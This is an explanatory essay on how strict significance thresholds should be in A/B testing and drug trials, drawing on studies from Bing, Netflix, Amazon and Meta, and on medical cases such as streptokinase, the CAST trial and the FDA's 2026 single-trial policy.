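Small costs matter less in the eBay model because it has no group of features with exactly zero effect. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's population, a result slightly above zero probably comes from one of the 70% of changes that do nothing, and launching that change is a waste. The estimate that about 70% of effects were truly zero among Optimizely's customers supports their assumption. A company whose failed ideas do nothing should be wary of a threshold near 0.5, even if its launches cost very little.

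Schultzberg and Frånberg think zero cost may be realistic for reworded text or a reordered list, but they doubt it is for new features, components built on large language models or anything that competes for space in the app.

### Rare large successes

The best testing strategy also depends on whether a company's gains come from many modest improvements or a few very large ones. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues studied about 1,505 Bing experiments for *A/B Testing*, a 2018 working paper that became *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020). They found that very large effects were far more common than a normal distribution would predict, a pattern called fat tails.

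Under a normal distribution, an effect four standard deviations above the average is about 700 times as rare as one two standard deviations above it. In the tail of the distribution from the Bing study, doubling an effect's size makes it only two to four times as rare. The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's historical gains, according to *The inequality of A/B testing*, which quotes the study.

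Fat tails favour many small tests over a few large ones. When most of the value comes from a few ideas with enormous effects, the company should spread its users over more ideas to find more of those effects, which even small tests can detect. If every idea has a modest effect, a small test is nearly worthless, because its result is too noisy to outweigh the expectation that the idea will fail. The company should then test fewer ideas, with more users in each test.

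Azevedo and his co-authors proved that the choice between small and large tests depends on whether the third moment of the distribution (the average of the effect's cubed size) is finite. An infinite third moment favours small tests. In the family of distributions they fitted, the third moment is infinite when the degrees of freedom, a parameter of the distribution, is three or less. They estimated the degrees of freedom at between 1 and 2 for Bing, and Goldberg and Johndrow estimated it at 2.31 for eBay, so both estimates favour small tests.

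The average Bing test used about 20 million users. The working paper estimated that running more, smaller tests would increase the gains almost in proportion to the number of tests. Bing could run 20% more tests just by no longer screening out ideas beforehand. The model assumes that experiments cost nothing to run and that the gains from different launches can be added together.

Sudijono and colleagues found that Netflix would do best to run many small tests, even if effects are normally distributed. With 250 million users, the ideal number of tests was several orders of magnitude above current practice. Adding a fixed cost per test lowered the ideal number, but it was still at least several times current practice. This assumes a huge supply of ideas as good as the current ones, and they acknowledge that quality might fall as a team tests more. The best number of tests is also much smaller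 if the company can launch only one of the ideas.

The evidence for running many small tests supports a looser threshold only indirectly. An idea with a very large effect will usually pass at either 0.05 or 0.20. If such ideas produce three quarters of the gains, as at Bing, the choice of threshold mainly affects the other quarter.

A looser level can still help by letting the company run more tests. At 0.20 and 80% power, the traffic it used to test 100 ideas at 0.05 would be enough for 174. If 10% of those are good, the company would adopt about 13.9 good ideas and 15.7 empty ones. It would gain 5.9 units more than at 0.05, compared with 1.36 more when it kept the sample sizes the same. But it would need 74 more ideas. Even if launches are free, the extra tests pay off only if each additional idea costs less than 8% of a good idea's value to develop and test.

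The size of the test can also matter more than the threshold. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors* (Azevedo, Mao and colleagues, 2020) considers a firm with 1,000 business units, such as shops. The firm's average innovation lowers revenue by 5%, and the effects have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Including every unit in the experiment would cost 1% of revenue.

The best plan is to test 110 units and use a one-sided threshold of about 0.28, which gives an expected profit of 0.16% of revenue. A conventional plan with 890 units and a threshold of 0.05 would lose 0.535%. Correcting only its threshold would reduce the loss to 0.50%, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from testing too many units. If experimenting costs a tenth as much, the conventional plan earns 0.27% and the best plan earns 0.33%. Correcting only the threshold raises the conventional plan's profit to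 0.30%, about half of the difference.

### Testing the rules on past tests

The results so far come from models, and a company might prefer to estimate how much it would have earned if it had used a different threshold in the past. The obvious method, adding up the measured gains of the changes that would have passed, always favours a looser threshold. Every change that was ahead adds to the total, even if it was ahead by luck, so the best policy would appear to be launching everything with a measured gain above zero.

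Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid this bias with cross-validation. They randomly divide the users in each past test into, say, ten parts. They apply the decision rule to nine parts and measure the gain from its choice on the tenth. They repeat this until each part has been the tenth and average the results. The tenth part contains different users, so a change that was lucky in the other nine is no more likely to be lucky there, and its measured gain is unbiased.

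The method has a small bias of its own, because the rule is applied to only nine tenths of the data and will miss some changes that it would have detected with all of it. Splitting the data into more parts reduces this bias. The method also assumes that the gain from one launch doesn't depend on the others, which may be false if two teams build similar features.

Chou and colleagues applied it to 123 past tests at Netflix, most of which tried to increase viewing through changes such as better recommendations. The company's main goal was a long-term outcome that a short test measures poorly, so it made decisions on a proxy, a more sensitive metric that tends to move with the goal. They compared three rules:

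1. Launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in the old proxy.
2. Launch the version with the largest statistically significant gain in a new proxy.
3. Launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, provided that either proxy shows a significant gain.

The third rule would have produced an estimated 33% more total gain in the main goal than the first. Adding up the measured gains put the third rule far ahead of the second, but cross-validation showed that the two were about equally good.

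The 33% improvement is almost no evidence about whether 0.05 is too strict, because all three rules required statistical significance and the improvement came from choosing a better metric. The third rule was slightly looser than the second, since a change had two chances to be significant, but this made little difference. Chou and colleagues suggest using the method to compare thresholds and say it could easily include costs.

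Netflix did, however, adopt the new rule on weak evidence. The p-value for the 33% gain was between 0.07 and 0.09, depending on the number of parts. Chou and colleagues recommended the change anyway because the potential gain was large and the cost of implementing it was modest.

Using Amazon's past experiments, Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) found that launching at a significance level of 0.05 was "far from optimal" for the company's supply chain, and recommended choosing the launch rule from data instead.

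*Evaluating A/B Testing Methodologies via Sample Splitting* (2025) notes that the best share of changes to launch depends on implementation costs and capacity limits, which don't appear in test results. It therefore compares ways of ranking ideas at fixed launch rates between 5% and 35%. A company can use cross-validation on past tests to estimate how much more it would gain with a threshold of 0.20, but it must estimate the cost of the additional launches separately.

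### When the rule changes the ideas

Most of these calculations assume that teams would test the same kinds of ideas under any rule. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) gives evidence from Amazon that the rule affects what teams choose to test.

At Amazon, as at many companies, product teams choose what to test on a page or service that another team owns. The owners decide what may launch and have to deal with the complexity each launch adds. If a product team gets credit for the measured gains of its launches, noise works in its favour, because it gets a large reward for a lucky result but no penalty for an unlucky one, since that change doesn't launch. Kessler shows that under his assumptions such a team will run too many small tests of unambitious ideas.

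Kessler analyses the remedy of crediting teams with the expected effect, which discounts noisy results, instead of the measured effect. In 2024 the owners of one heavily used part of Amazon's site began to judge tests this way and changed their launch criteria at the same time. He compared the five months from September 2023 with the same months a year later, when Amazon's software enforced the new rules.

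The number of tests fell by about 15%, and their standard errors by over 30%. The spread of true effects roughly doubled on the primary metric, though that estimate is imprecise, and rose by about 60% on the secondary one. Launches fell by more than half, yet Kessler estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%. That estimate excludes the cost of complexity, so the real improvement may be larger.

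The study can't separate the effect of the new way of giving credit from that of the new launch criteria, and a reorganisation or some other change could have contributed. A company-wide trend is a less likely explanation, because another part of Amazon that kept the old system ran more tests with little change in their precision or in the spread of effects. But the result shows that a company can launch far fewer changes and still gain more, if its teams respond by testing bolder ideas more carefully.

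Suppose a team tests a useless change and gets credit for the measured lift if the change launches. The team's expected credit per test is 0.058 standard errors at a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 0.176 at 0.20. A company that moves from 0.05 to 0.20 without discounting noisy results therefore triples the expected credit for testing useless changes. At either threshold, that credit grows as the tests get noisier.

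## What waiting for more evidence costs

A strict threshold makes people wait, because a test needs more users to pass it and an unclear result often leads to another test. Meanwhile many of them keep the old option, which may be the worse one. The argument for acting sooner has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Keeping the old option is also a choice, and it can be the wrong one.
2. If the new option is better, everyone who still has the old one goes without the difference until somebody decides.
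3. More data improve a decision only if they could change it.
4. It is therefore worth waiting only if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the expected loss in the meantime.

The conclusion follows, but it doesn't favour any particular threshold. If most new options are slightly harmful, as may be true of ideas at a mature company, people lose nothing on average by keeping the old one. The harm then comes from the test itself, which gives half of its users an option that is probably slightly worse for them.

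### What another test is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with the information, minus the expected gain from the best decision without it. If no possible result would change the decision, the information is worth nothing to the person deciding.

Under the earlier assumptions about the shop's ideas, the expected gain from launching the green button was about 0.03 percentage points of conversion, or 32 extra sales per 100,000 visitors. Learning the button's exact effect would raise that expected gain by only another 12 or 13 sales per 100,000 visitors, because the shop could avoid launching green if it were worse.

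A second test of the same size would provide part of that. It has a 19% chance of changing the decision, and it would add about four sales per 100,000 later visitors. But during the test another 119,000 visitors would see blue, which would lose an expected 38 sales. The second test therefore gains more sales than it loses only if about a million more visitors will use the button afterwards, so a large shop should run it, while a small one should launch green now.

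In this calculation, the expected gain from launching is zero when a result lies exactly at the shop's cutoff, so the shop loses nothing by waiting, and a second test is more likely to change its decision. When a result is far above the cutoff, the shop gives up a large expected gain by waiting, and another test would almost never reverse the decision.

### When a decision can be undone

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. An irreversible choice eliminates it, but a company that can easily reverse its choice keeps most of it and can therefore act on weaker evidence.

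Suppose a change is equally likely to raise a shop's yearly profit by £100,000 or to lower it by £80,000. The shop will know which after one year, whether it launches the change or only tests it on a few customers. The shop is planning for the next ten years.

| Choice | Expected profit over ten years |
|---|---|
| Launch now, with no way back | £100,000 |
| Test for a year, then decide | £450,000 |
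| Launch now and undo it after a year if it failed | £460,000 |

The shop should go ahead if the launch is reversible and wait if it isn't, even though it expects to gain by launching. Undoing a change usually costs something, and in this example launching first is better as long as that cost is below £20,000.

The example assumes that the shop will find out if the change failed. In practice, seasonal swings and advertising campaigns hide a 1% loss in sales, and a team that has announced a success has little reason to look for a loss. A company that launches on weak evidence because it can change back should therefore keep a random group of users on the old version for a while and compare the two groups again to find out whether it needs to change back.

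### Test & Roll

A company can also account for the cost of waiting when it plans a test. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) calculates how large a test should be to maximize total earnings from the test and everything after it. Email marketing tools already use this two-stage design of testing and then rolling out. In one example, a tool sends each of two subject lines to 8,910 customers, then sends the more successful one to the rest of a list of 59,404.

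Let *N* be the number of customers the decision will affect, including those in the test, and let *n* be the number who see each version during the test. A larger test makes it more likely that the company picks the better version, but leaves fewer customers to benefit from the choice.

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the metric across customers. Feit and Berman assume that the true average of each version comes from the same normal prior, with standard deviation *v*. The ratio *r* = σ²/*v*² is then the number of customers whose responses reveal as much about a version as the prior does. If the company adopts whichever version leads, its expected gain over choosing at random is

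(*N* − 2*n*) × (*v*/√π) × √(*n*/(*n* + *r*))

The first factor is the number of customers left after the test. The second is what each of them would gain if the company always knew the better version. The third is the share of that gain the test secures. The product is largest when

*n* = √(*Nr*/4 + (3*r*/4)²) − 3*r*/4

The formula contains no significance level or power. The chance of picking the wrong version follows from the best test size.

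Feit and Berman estimated a prior from 2,101 past website tests, with an average click rate of 68% and a *v* of 3 percentage points. At that click rate, σ is 0.466, so *r* is about 242. With 100,000 customers, the best test shows each page to 2,284 customers. A conventional test, designed to detect a 2% lift at a two-sided threshold of 0.05 with 80% power, would need 18,468 per page. The table compares these two tests with some alternatives, assuming the site always adopts the leading page. The row for 0.20 uses the same formulas.

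| Plan | Customers per page in the test | Chance of adopting the worse page | Extra conversions over choosing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test at 0.05 | 18,468 | 3.6% | 1,060 |
| The same, corrected for the limited population | 13,487 | 4.2% | 1,225 |
| Conventional test at 0.20 | 10,607 | 4.8% | 1,319 |
| Test & Roll | 2,284 | 10.0% | 1,536 |
| Knowing the better page in advance | 0 | 0% | 1,693 |

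The conventional test picks the wrong page less often than Test & Roll but produces 476 fewer conversions, because more than a third of the customers are in the test and half of those see the worse page. Test & Roll picks the wrong page one time in ten, but mostly when the pages are nearly equal. The average wrong choice lowers the click rate by 0.8 points, whereas the average gap between two pages is 3.4 points. Raising the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 recovers about half of the lost conversions.

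Part of the gain comes from adopting whichever page leads in the small test. If the site instead kept its old page unless the new one beat it at a two-sided threshold of 0.05, it would lose 258 of the 1,536 extra conversions. At a threshold of 0.20, it would lose 116.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. The best test size grows roughly with the square root of *N*, so the conventional test is too small for a site with more than about 5.8 million customers. A site with 10 million should show each page to about 24,400 of them. Waiting hurts a small site because the test includes a large share of all the customers it will ever serve.

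The effects assumed in the prior are also large for a mature site, where most changes move a metric by a fraction of a percent. If *v* were 0.3 points instead of 3, there would be so little to gain that the length of the test would hardly matter. The best test would have 12,416 customers per page and produce 74 extra conversions, compared with 70 for the conventional test.

A more extreme example in Feit's slides on *Test & Roll* has the same problem. For a display advertising campaign with a million customers, the *Test & Roll* formula gives a test size of 11,391 customers per ad, while the conventional formula gives 4.8 million, more than the whole campaign has. But the prior came from average sales in the control groups of five past experiments, which ranged from 4.9 to 17.6 per customer. Two ads in the same campaign would probably differ much less. If the spread were a tenth as large,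 the best test would need about 83,000 customers per ad.

Feit and Berman also assume that launching costs nothing and, in this version of the model, that both pages are equally promising before the test. When the prior favours one version, they choose the one with the higher expected value after the test, which may not be the one that performed better in it. If the company knows the old version well, they recommend showing the new one to more customers, since there is more to learn about it.

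A multi-armed bandit avoids the fixed split. It starts with both versions and gradually sends more customers to whichever looks better, so fewer people see the worse one. In the website example, Thompson sampling, a common bandit method, earned 136 more conversions than Test & Roll. But one of the *Test & Roll* authors said in a discussion of the paper on Andrew Gelman's blog that many companies had tried bandits and given up. Because versions changed at random on a live site, engineers had to test and maintain several at once, and customer service didn't know which one a customer had seen.

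### A looser level is not an early stop

A team in a hurry can use a looser significance threshold, or it can keep the usual threshold and stop the test as soon as the result is significant. The second choice can produce many more false positives, even though it seems stricter.

Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated a team that checks its results after every pair of users, stops when the new version is ahead at a one-sided 0.05, and gives up after 5,000 users per group. When there was no real effect, the team declared the new version the winner 30.3% of the time. A team that checks only once, at a two-sided level of 0.20, does so 10% of the time.

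Stopping a test as soon as the measured difference crosses the significance threshold raises the false positive rate, because the difference fluctuates as data come in. At any one check, chance alone puts it above the threshold only 5% of the time, but over thousands of checks it is much more likely to cross at least once, and one crossing ends the test. The longer the team is willing to continue, the higher the false positive rate.

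Some commercial platforms report the probability that the new version is better instead of a p-value. If the platform assumes nothing about likely effects, stopping when this probability first passes 95% is the same rule, with the same 30.3% rate. A company with a realistic prior can check the results whenever it likes and launch when the expected gain is large enough, because the expected gain given the data doesn't depend on why the test stopped. This protects the company only if its prior is roughly right.

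Two kinds of test allow early stopping without raising the false positive rate. One is the group sequential test, whose threshold is much stricter at the first planned look at the data than at the last. In the common O'Brien–Fleming version, a test with an overall one-sided level of 0.05 has only about a 0.6% chance of a false positive in its first half, so its final threshold can be close to that of an ordinary test.

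An always-valid test has no planned looks and no fixed end. One kind stops when the Bayes factor reaches a set threshold. If there is no effect, the Bayes factor behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a fair game, and who has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. A team that stops only when the Bayes factor reaches 20 therefore keeps its false positive rate at or below 5%, however often it checks. For a two-sided level of 0.20, the team can stop at 5 and still check as often as it likes.

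In another of Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulations, the real effects were 0.2 standard deviations and each test could have up to 1,000 users per group. A group sequential test with 14 looks detected 99.6% of the effects, after an average of 430 users per group, and had a false positive rate of 5.1%. An always-valid test of a different kind detected 95.5%, after an average of 392 users, and had a false positive rate of 1.3%.

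For an effect of that size, sequential testing reduces the number of users needed by more than half, while raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.20 reduces it by 43%. But sequential testing reduces the number only slightly when the effect is small. When there is no effect, it doesn't reduce the number at all unless the team also has a rule for stopping tests that are unlikely to find one. A team can also combine the two methods.

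Results from real tests are harder to interpret. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (Zaidi, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) applied three stopping rules to 345 experiments at Meta on day 7 and compared the decisions with the day 14 results.

| Rule on day 7 | Launches recommended | Not a significant gain on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal rule based on a 90% interval | 78 | 50 |
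| Always-valid p-value below 0.05 | 32 | 17 |
| Over 90% predicted chance of success on day 14 | 26 | 8 |

Under the third rule, a team uses the first week's data to simulate the second week many times, and launches if most simulations end in success. This rule did best, but the comparison favours it because it is designed to predict the day 14 result. A change without a significant gain after two weeks may still be a small improvement. The results show that a team that launches informally after one week and then finishes the test will often reverse its judgment. All three rules were more useful for stopping failures, since each correctly ended more than 150 experiments after a week and freed their users for other tests.

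### Clot-dissolving drugs

Most heart attacks begin when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart. Streptokinase dissolves clots, and researchers ran 33 trials of it as an intravenous treatment between 1959 and 1988. *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (Lau, Antman and colleagues, 1992) pooled these trials in chronological order, recalculating the result after each one. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the odds of death were 26% lower with streptokinase, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 41%. The next 25 trials enrolled 34,542 more patients and barely changed the estimate.

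In a companion paper, *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials* (1992), the same group compared the pooled evidence with the advice in medical reviews and textbooks. According to the summary in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, after the trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, it took 13 years for more than half of the experts to recommend them. In 1987 the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still said that their benefit was unproven.

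If the pooled estimate was right, many people died because of the wait. About 19% of the untreated patients in the early trials died, so the drug would have prevented about four deaths per 100 patients treated.

A looser threshold would have done little to prevent the delay, which arose because nobody had combined the results. The confidence interval for 1973 implies a two-sided p-value of about 0.008, well below the conventional 0.05. The eight trials averaged about 300 patients each. A trial of that size would detect a benefit this large about 16% of the time at a two-sided threshold of 0.05 and 38% of the time at 0.20, so most of the trials would still have looked like failures at the looser threshold. Pooling all eight gave far more information without requiring anything more from patients.

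The evidence in 1973 may also have been less conclusive than it seems. Someone who pools the results after every trial and stops at the first significant pooled result is peeking, just like the team that checks its A/B test every day. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, repeated the analysis with a sequential boundary that allowed for repeated looks and for differences between the trials. The evidence did not cross the boundary until 1985. By then, researchers had launched GISSI and ISIS-2, the two very large trials that finally persuaded most doctors. When Boesen and Gluud assumed larger differences between the trials, the evidence did not cross the boundary until the end of GISSI.

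Boesen and Gluud also doubted that anyone should have pooled the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo, others with the blood thinner heparin, and others with no treatment. Several were not blinded or had uncertain randomisation, and the trials counted deaths over periods ranging from three weeks to six months. Before GISSI and ISIS-2, only one large trial had been both blinded and placebo-controlled. They therefore considered the two large trials justified. They acknowledged that they had not registered their analysis in advance and that other reasonable choices might have given different results. They also work at the institution that developed the sequential method.

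A p-value accounts for chance but not for bad randomisation, so a lower p-value couldn't have removed this doubt. Better trials could, which may be a good reason to wait even after a result is significant. Egger and Davey Smith (1995), in *Misleading meta-analysis*, contrasted streptokinase with magnesium, another heart-attack treatment, which had looked effective, safe and simple in pooled trials but turned out not to be. Streptokinase is a famous example partly because it worked, and people who remember only such cases will overestimate how much harm waiting does.

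*Accumulating Research* reviewed many cumulative meta-analyses and found several in which existing trials could have settled the question earlier and spared later participants from receiving a placebo. The sensible response is to pool the existing evidence before starting each new trial and to judge its quality as well as its p-value.

### The CAST trial

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats very effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, and many doctors also gave them to survivors with few or no symptoms, expecting to save lives. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cited the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one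 of the two drugs.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevented deaths. Investigators first gave patients the drugs and kept only those whose extra beats had largely disappeared. They then assigned these patients at random to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. The CAST *Preliminary report* (1989) covered an average of ten months. In that time, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, so the drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5.

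A stricter threshold would not have kept doctors from making this mistake. The drugs did suppress extra heartbeats, and the effect was large enough to pass at 0.05 or 0.0001, but doctors wrongly assumed that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths. A website that measures clicks because it can't measure sales takes a similar risk, with much lower stakes. When regulators approve a drug based on a proxy outcome, as they do under accelerated approval, the p-value doesn't measure the risk that the proxy is misleading.

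CAST also shows the limits of reversibility in medicine, because doctors could stop prescribing the drugs within days but could not undo the deaths. An individual doctor would not have noticed the harm either, since some deaths are normal among these patients. A doctor treating 20 of them over ten months would expect one or two deaths on the drugs and fewer than one without them. Only a randomised comparison could reveal the difference, and doctors were already prescribing the drugs widely before anyone completed one.

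The case is mainly about a proxy, but the trial's monitors also had to choose how much evidence to demand. The original design used a one-sided level of 0.05 because the investigators did not aim to prove harm. DeMets and Friedman report in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that, before recruitment began, the safety board changed the requirement for benefit to a one-sided 0.025 and added a sequential boundary for harm. The board treated the boundary as advice so that it could stop earlier or later.

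In September 1988 the board saw the first results, with the groups labelled only as Drug X and Drug Y. There had been 3 sudden deaths in one group and 19 in the other. A simple comparison gives a p-value of about 0.001, and the result would have crossed the boundary for harm. The board chose not to learn which group was which, because it had seen only about 5% of the expected deaths. Within weeks, a check found deaths that clinics had not yet reported. The corrected count was 10 against 22, which gives a p-value of about 0.05 and would not have crossed the boundary.

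The board stopped the two drugs in April 1989, when the trial had recorded about 15% of the expected events. According to DeMets and Friedman, if the board stopped too early, doctors might not believe the result and would go on prescribing the drugs to patients outside the trial, but if it stopped too late, patients in the trial would die for evidence that nobody needed. So in medicine another trial, or a longer one, can be valuable even when the investigators are convinced, because other people have to act on the result. A company that can change its own button doesn't have this reason to keep testing.

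The board faced the same choice with a third drug, moricizine, which stayed in the trial because its early results were slightly favourable. By April 1991, 12 patients had died suddenly in the first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 on a placebo. This did not cross the boundary for harm, so the board waited three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the board ended the trial. The wait strengthened the evidence but exposed more patients to a drug that was already unlikely to help them.

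Doctors may have overreacted to CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended the result from heart attack survivors to people with many other heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. Some of those patients may be going without a useful drug, but nobody knows how many would benefit because no trial has tested it directly in them.

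## The error levels that drug trials and regulators use

Before CAST began, its safety board tightened the level for showing a benefit from a one-sided 0.05 to 0.025, which is the usual level for a trial meant to get a drug approved. Across medicine, the accepted chance of a false positive depends mainly on what happens to a drug that passes, and it ranges from as much as 20% in some small early trials to less than 0.1% for two large trials together.

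### Why early trials can be lenient

A new drug usually goes through three phases of testing before doctors can prescribe it. Dworkin and colleagues describe phase 1 trials as the first in humans. These often use healthy volunteers and give an initial idea of the drug's safety. Phase 2 trials are typically the first in patients with the disease and look for preliminary evidence that the drug works. Phase 2 trials of pain drugs enrol between 50 and 300 people. Phase 3 trials are large confirmatory trials, and are usually the pivotal ones, on which a regulator bases its approval decision. Phase 4 trials usually take place once the drug is on sale, for example to study older patients or longer treatment.

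If a useless drug passes phase 2, its developer wastes money on a phase 3 trial and some patients risk side effects. But the phase 3 trial will probably stop the drug before it reaches routine care. If a useful drug fails phase 2, the developer may abandon it, and then no later trial will correct the mistake. So it is reasonable to accept more false positives in phase 2 than in phase 3.

Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 2 and ten of them work. If the trials have 90% power at a one-sided level of 0.10 (a two-sided 0.20), nine good drugs and nine useless ones will pass. If the phase 3 trials have 90% power at a one-sided 0.025, about eight good drugs and 0.2 useless ones will pass both phases. Using 0.025 in phase 2 as well, with the same number of patients, would cut phase 2 power to 73%, and 6.5 good drugs would pass both phases. The 0.10 level therefore adds about 1.6 good drugs and less than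 0.2 useless ones. It also requires 8.5 more phase 3 trials, or about five for each additional good drug.

Phase 2 trials of cancer drugs often have no control group. Investigators give everyone the drug and compare the results with those of earlier patients. Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of two-stage designs of Phase 2 single-arm trials in glioblastoma*, write that such designs typically allow false positive and false negative rates of up to 20%. These trials test only for improvement, so a 20% false positive rate is one-sided. It is equivalent to a two-sided threshold of 0.40, twice the 0.2 proposed for product tests.

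Investigators often choose a level stricter than 20%. Yoo and colleagues reviewed 29 trials in glioblastoma, one of the deadliest cancers, and related brain tumours. Eleven trials used a level of 5%, eleven used 10%, one used 7.5%, and six did not report one. The 10% level is one-sided, so it is equivalent to the two-sided 0.20 that Trencseni suggested for startups.

All of the trials had two stages, so that investigators could stop early if a drug looked useless. One tested evofosfamide in patients whose tumours no longer responded to another treatment. About 11% of similar patients in the past had gone four months without their disease getting worse, and the investigators hoped to raise this to 29%. They planned to treat 11 patients and stop if fewer than two reached four months. If two or more did, they would treat 22 more, and the drug would pass if at least seven of the 33 reached four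 months. A useless drug would have about a 66% chance of being dropped after the first 11 patients, and a drug as good as the investigators hoped would have a 13% chance of being dropped then.

Two of the 29 trials found that a treatment worked. At the error levels these trials used, about two would have succeeded by chance even if every treatment were useless. A positive phase 2 result therefore supports running another trial, but it is a poor reason to start treating patients.

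The actual false positive rate may also be higher than the stated one, because past patients may have been sicker or had worse care. Yoo and colleagues cite a simulation in which the false positive rate was two to four times as high when the true success rate without the drug differed from the assumed rate by five percentage points. Only nine of the 29 trials gave a source for their assumed rate. A trial with a nominal level of 5% and a badly chosen comparison can therefore have a higher false positive rate than a randomised trial at 10%.

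### Substantial evidence and the custom of two trials

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The law defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts fairly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. The law doesn't specify a significance level. The usual threshold, a one-sided 0.025, is a convention. FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes it as common.

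The custom of requiring two successful trials dates from the 1960s, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as trials in a related disease or research on how the drug acts in the body.

An ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial at a one-sided 0.025, and a 0.0625% chance (0.025 × 0.025) of passing two independent trials. Dropping the second trial without replacing it therefore makes a false positive forty times as likely, while moving a product test from 0.05 to 0.20 makes one only four times as likely. But the two-trial standard starts from a much lower rate. Even with one trial, an ineffective drug has the same 2.5% chance of passing as a new button with no effect tested at a two-sided 0.05.

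The figure of 0.0625% assumes that the company runs exactly two trials. If it runs five and needs any two to succeed, an ineffective drug has about a 0.6% chance of passing, nearly ten times as high. This matters in fields such as pain treatment, where Dworkin and colleagues note that few if any established drugs succeed consistently in trials. The FDA says in its draft that it will consider all relevant trials, including failures, which limits the advantage of running many.

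A single large trial can protect against chance as well as two smaller ones, with fewer patients. Two trials with 90% power each have an 81% chance of both succeeding. A single trial with 81% power at a one-sided level of 0.000625 has the same false-positive and false-negative rates as the pair and needs about 20% fewer patients in total. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in an interview for Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that many of the heart trials he had worked on were large enough to essentially meet the statistical criteria behind the two-trial custom.

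The second trial is more useful against errors that a p-value doesn't measure. If patients can guess from side effects that they are on the drug, a larger trial will only estimate the biased result more precisely. The FDA points out that two identical trials can share such a flaw, so two trials with different designs may be more convincing. For instance, a diabetes drug could succeed in one trial with patients treated only by diet and exercise, and in another with patients already taking several drugs.

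### One trial becomes the default

In February 2026 Martin Makary, the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that the agency would normally ask for one trial instead of two. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) set the new default as "one adequate and well-controlled study, combined with confirmatory evidence".

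Prasad and Makary acknowledged that a second trial cuts the chance of a false positive from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. But they argued that this protection mattered most when companies knew little about how the substances they tested worked. Companies now study a drug's mechanism in detail, and the FDA can check whether the drug changes the body in the expected way before it affects survival. They also argued that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that reviewers could examine a single trial more carefully. A pivotal trial may take years and, by the estimates they cite, costs $30 million to $150 million.

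Their main example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. It later reduced deaths enough to show up in national cancer statistics. This is a good argument for approving such a drug quickly, but a weaker one about how many trials to require, because a drug that effective would pass two trials as easily as one. The number of trials matters most for drugs with modest effects, whose results are hard to distinguish from chance.

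A successful trial with 90% power at a one-sided 0.025 multiplies the odds that a drug works by 36 (0.90 divided by 0.025). Confirmatory evidence would have to multiply the odds by as much to fully replace a second trial. Successful trials of very similar drugs might be strong enough evidence, but a plausible mechanism often isn't. For example, the drugs that killed patients in CAST also had a plausible mechanism.

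Prasad and Makary made exceptions for some of these cases. They said the FDA may ask for another trial if a drug has a vague or nonspecific mechanism, if the trial has a weakness, or if the outcome is short-term, changeable or only a proxy for health. These exceptions could apply to many psychiatric drugs, since Dworkin and colleagues warn that placebo effects in psychiatry and pain vary and can be large. Yet an investment analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive expected the new policy to help psychiatry, among other fields.

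Approval based on one pivotal trial was already common, so the announcement changed practice less than it might seem. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines that reached the US market in 2020 had only one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study. Prasad and Makary replied that defaults influence people and institutions, and they expected a surge in drug development. If the surge consists mostly of less promising drugs, the share of approved drugs that don't work will rise even if the FDA applies the same test to each.

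### What former officials objected to

In Al-Faruque's report, former officials mostly criticised how the FDA had made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data it was based on and whether anyone other than Prasad and Makary had been involved. He thought a two-page opinion piece could not replace a detailed explanation, and that unpredictable rules might discourage investment. He also asked whether other countries would lower their own standards in response. Califf found the other factors in the article reasonable but wanted more detail, including how the FDA would monitor drugs after approval. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer centre for many years, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the change and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving.

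These complaints are right that the article gave no method for judging whether confirmatory evidence is strong enough. Without one, a company can't tell what it needs to provide, and an outsider can't tell how much the FDA has loosened the standard. But the complaints don't show that one trial is too few.

### When a second trial is worth having

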